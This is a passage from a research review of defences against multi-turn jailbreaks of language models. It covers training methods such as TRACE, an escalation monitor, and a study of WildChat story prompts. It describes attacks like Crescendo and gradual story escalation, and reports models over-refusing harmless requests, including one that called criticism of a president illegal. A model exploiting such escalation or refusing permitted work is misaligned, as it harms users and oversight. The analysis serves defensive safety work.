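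With both stages, the attack success rate on eight-turn SafeMT conversations fell from 48.92% to 28.06% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Training on SPA-VL, which contains only single-turn data, was nearly as good, with a rate of 30.90%. *SaFeR-Steer* reports very different results for SPA-VL.

The conversations had a clearer advantage in usefulness. GPT-4o rated TAD-Align's answers more helpful than the untrained Qwen model's 63% of the time, compared with 33% for SPA-VL's. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, another small model, SPA-VL raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 17.00% to 27.01%, while TAD-Align lowered it to 12.76%.

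SafeMT was not part of the training data, but Zhu also led its development, so SafeMT and the training data may rest on the same assumptions about what an attack looks like. Zhu and colleagues name role-play and storytelling as known weak points but give no separate results for them. They also caution that the model's robustness to deliberate jailbreaks remains unverified.

### Conversation as an ordinary skill

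Models also lose some general ability in conversations, even when nobody is attacking them. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a judge model compare a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request alone. If the conversation made no difference, each answer would win half the time, but GPT-5 Chat's answers in conversation won only 40.2% of the time.

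Olmo 3 7B, an open model, scored 30.1% on a test unrelated to refusal. Adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations to its imitation training raised the score to 42.9%. The conversations contained no attacks and were simple to make, because a program wrote related questions independently and put them before an existing prompt.

Part of the multi-turn safety gap may therefore come from a general lack of practice with conversations. This is especially plausible where the judge also marks down clumsy refusals. But the extra imitation training lowered Olmo's score on an instruction-following test from 81.3 to 76.7 and on a general knowledge test from 66.7 to 61.4. When Graf and colleagues added conversations to preference training instead, the win rate rose from 35.0% to 41.2% and the other two scores hardly changed.

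### How TRACE learns from single prompts

Li and colleagues developed the TRACE method alongside their limit on multi-turn risk. It trains on only 400 examples, each with a harmful request, a safe reply and a harmful reply, and uses no conversations. It differs from other methods in which words of those replies the training concentrates on.

For the safe reply, TRACE estimates how much each word contributes to refusing. It compares two frozen copies of the original model, one of them edited so that it no longer refuses. If the ordinary copy finds a word much likelier than the edited copy does, the word is probably part of a refusal. In "I cannot name the guest", the obvious candidate is "cannot". But the model had to begin with "I" to get there, so each word also receives half the credit of the word after it:

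G = r + 0.5 × G of the next word

Here r is the difference between the two copies' log probabilities for the word. Suppose r is 1.5 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", and the other words contribute nothing. Then "cannot" gets a credit of 2 and "I" gets 1.5 + 1, or 2.5. Training therefore puts more weight on the opening word than a word-by-word comparison would suggest. This may suit conversations, since the model chooses a new opening word every turn.

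In the harmful reply, TRACE selects up to ten positions where the probability of the harmful word has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. At each position, it targets that word and the model's most likely alternatives so that the model doesn't switch to a synonym. TRACE picks these alternatives by probability, not meaning, so they can include harmless words.

A further penalty discourages abrupt changes to the model. It is meant to replace the harmless examples that developers usually mix into the training data to protect a model's other abilities.

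### What TRACE achieved

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on five open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, using seven multi-turn attacks on each. They report a mean attack success rate of 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for "previous methods".

The second figure matches the mean for a single rival method, W-DOOR, which used the same 400 training examples. Before training, the models had a mean of about 57%. Choosing the best rival method for each model gives a mean of 51.88%. None of the rival methods used conversations for training, so neither comparison shows whether TRACE beats multi-turn training. On the two largest models, W-DOOR also ran without its word weights or its harmless examples, which may have weakened it.

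Some results for those two models are doubtful as well. Before training, Qwen-3.5-27B has exactly the same success rate as Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Six of W-DOOR's seven multi-turn results on Qwen-3.6-27B also match its results on Llama. The averages below therefore cover only the three smaller models:

| Attack | User's messages | Before training | After TRACE |
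|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's human jailbreaks | Fixed | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| SafeDialBench | Fixed | 44.0% | 16.2% |
| RACE | Adapted to replies | 38.9% | 12.6% |
| ActorAttack | Adapted to replies | 52.8% | 16.4% |
| Crescendo | Adapted to replies | 57.8% | 30.7% |
| STAR | Adapted to replies | 66.4% | 42.9% |
| X-Teaming | Adapted to replies | 91.8% | 51.8% |
| Mean | | 59.5% | 27.0% |

The improvement remains without the doubtful rows. It also appears under two different judges, because a separate classifier scored the human jailbreaks. But Crescendo, the closest of these attacks to a gradually built story, still succeeded nearly a third of the time.

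X-Teaming's high score is partly due to its budget of about 70 turns per task. A task counted as a success if the judge marked even one reply harmful, so an independent 1% chance of that at each turn would produce a success rate of 50.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of turns, and Li and colleagues give an example in which the judge counted a refusal as a successful attack.

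The Llama results may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose TRACE's settings by running the test attacks on that model. The method is clearly sensitive to how much of each word's credit is passed back. Passing back half gave a mean of 27.14%, compared with 43.55% for none and 40.26% for nine tenths. The gains don't seem to depend entirely on tuning to the test, since similar settings lowered the mean by about 36 percentage points on Gemma-3-1B and 29 on Qwen-3.5-9B, compared with 33 on Llama. But on Qwen-3.6-27B, the mean fell by only about 13 points.

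TRACE is good evidence that single-turn training can transfer to conversations, but it also suggests that transfer depends heavily on the training method. On Llama, ordinary preference training with the same 400 examples lowered the mean success rate only from 59.87% to 58.91%, and five of the seven rival methods raised it.

The attacks were quite different in form from the training data, since the model was trained only on single requests. This makes the test harder than one using conversations from the same source as the training set. Some of Scale AI's human jailbreaks used fiction, but Li and colleagues don't report those separately.

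A direct comparison would require training three copies of one model: one with TRACE on single prompts, one with ordinary methods on conversations, and one with a TRACE-like method on conversations. For the publisher, the test would then need gradually escalating stories about novels that none of the copies had seen in training.

### Watching the shape of a conversation

A separate monitor could watch for escalation without changing the model. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) represents each message's wording or meaning as a list of numbers, so that a conversation becomes a path. It then uses features such as how far the path travels and whether it turns back to predict whether a Crescendo attack will succeed.

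The program's predictions of which attacks succeeded initially had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.991, but it could do well just by measuring length. Failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack ranks above a randomly chosen failed one, and guessing scores 0.5.

When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six turns, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. The signal was weak but came early enough to be useful, while an ordinary content filter did no better than chance after four turns. However, about seven in ten of the six-turn warnings were wrong.

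All 7,525 conversations in the study were attacks, so the results show how well the monitor separates attacks that will succeed from those that will fail, but not whether it can tell an attack from ordinary fiction. A detective story also moves steadily from harmless scenes towards a murder, and its path might look much the same. The publisher would need to test the monitor on ordinary stories before letting it interrupt anyone.

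### The price of stricter refusal

Scale AI's testers complained that hardened models refused harmless questions, and TRACE shows the same problem. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.48% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are short questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. After TRACE training, it refused 17.23%.

Li and colleagues could adjust the balance by changing the strength of the penalty on abrupt changes:

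| Setting | Mean multi-turn ASR | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| Weak penalty (0.01) | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| Default (0.05) | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| Strong penalty (0.1) | 25.6% | 22.9% |
| Strongest penalty (0.2) | 23.6% | 47.5% |

Most of the protection came at the weakest setting. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 prevented only two more attacks in every hundred, but made the model refuse another quarter of the safe prompts. A developer who checked only general-knowledge tests would miss this problem, because the score on one such test fell only from 67.63% to 66.16% between the weakest and strongest settings.

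Models can also refuse harmless requests partway through a conversation. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model listed common criticisms of political leaders, then refused to say which ones people make of the current president, describing such criticism as illegal or harmful. The subject had hardly changed, but the question had become more specific, as questions in a story naturally do.

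### How people actually write stories with chatbots

Innocent novels also darken gradually, so a defence against gradual escalation needs to allow for how ordinary writers behave. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. They linked edited versions of the same prompt into trees, with the earliest version at the root.

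In 83.1% of trees that contained a jailbreak, the first jailbreak prompt was at the root. People who used an explicit jailbreak in a story prompt therefore usually included it from the start instead of adding it after a refusal.

The study doesn't establish that gradual escalation is rare. About 94% of the links between prompts joined separate conversations, because people often opened a new chat to try another version. The trees therefore trace how a prompt changed across attempts rather than how a story grew within one conversation. The researchers also left out follow-up requests to revise a story, where gradual escalation would occur. A single step in an escalation, such as a request to let the cook finish her sentence, may also contain nothing that anyone would label a jailbreak.

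In the logs, users who re-sent a refused prompt both in the same conversation and in a new one succeeded 28% of the time in the new conversation and 7% of the time in the old one. This again suggests that one refusal makes the next more likely, so an innocent writer who is mistakenly refused may have trouble continuing the same story.

Mistaken refusals were probably uncommon in these logs. The models refused about 23% of story prompts with sexual or similarly explicit content, but only 1.9% of the others. Some of those other refusals may have been justified, since a prompt can be harmful without being explicit. The rate also comes from older models answering individual prompts, half of them 114 words or shorter.

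### Measuring over-refusal in a long novel

Even a low refusal rate can spoil a long project. If each request had an independent 1.9% chance of refusal, at least one refusal would occur in 31.9% of stories with 20 requests and 85.3% of stories with 100. Real refusals probably cluster in darker stories, so they would affect fewer writers but interrupt some of them repeatedly.

None of the methods above was tested for its effect on ordinary long-form fiction. XSTest and similar benchmarks use isolated prompts, and the helpfulness scores for multi-turn training come mostly from conversations with a harmful aim, where a good refusal counts as helpful. A model trained with one of these methods could score well on all of these measures and still refuse to continue a harmless crime novel after many chapters.

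The publisher could measure the harm to ordinary fiction by having people write whole stories with the assistant before and after training, including stories that become violent or frightening but contain no forbidden requests. It should report how many stories were finished without a mistaken refusal, as well as the rate of mistaken refusals per message. To reduce these refusals, it could pair each training story that ends in a forbidden request with one that grows just as dark but ends in a permitted request. The assistant would then have to learn to judge the request itself, because the story's mood would no longer indicate whether to refuse.

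Counting refusals will miss some of the damage to ordinary fiction. An assistant that has the cook blame a bad dream at turn three of the murder story keeps the murderer's name secret without interrupting the scene, which is a good outcome. If it does the same when the cook is about to reveal who broke the teapot, it ruins the joke without refusing anything. Readers would have to compare the stories to notice.
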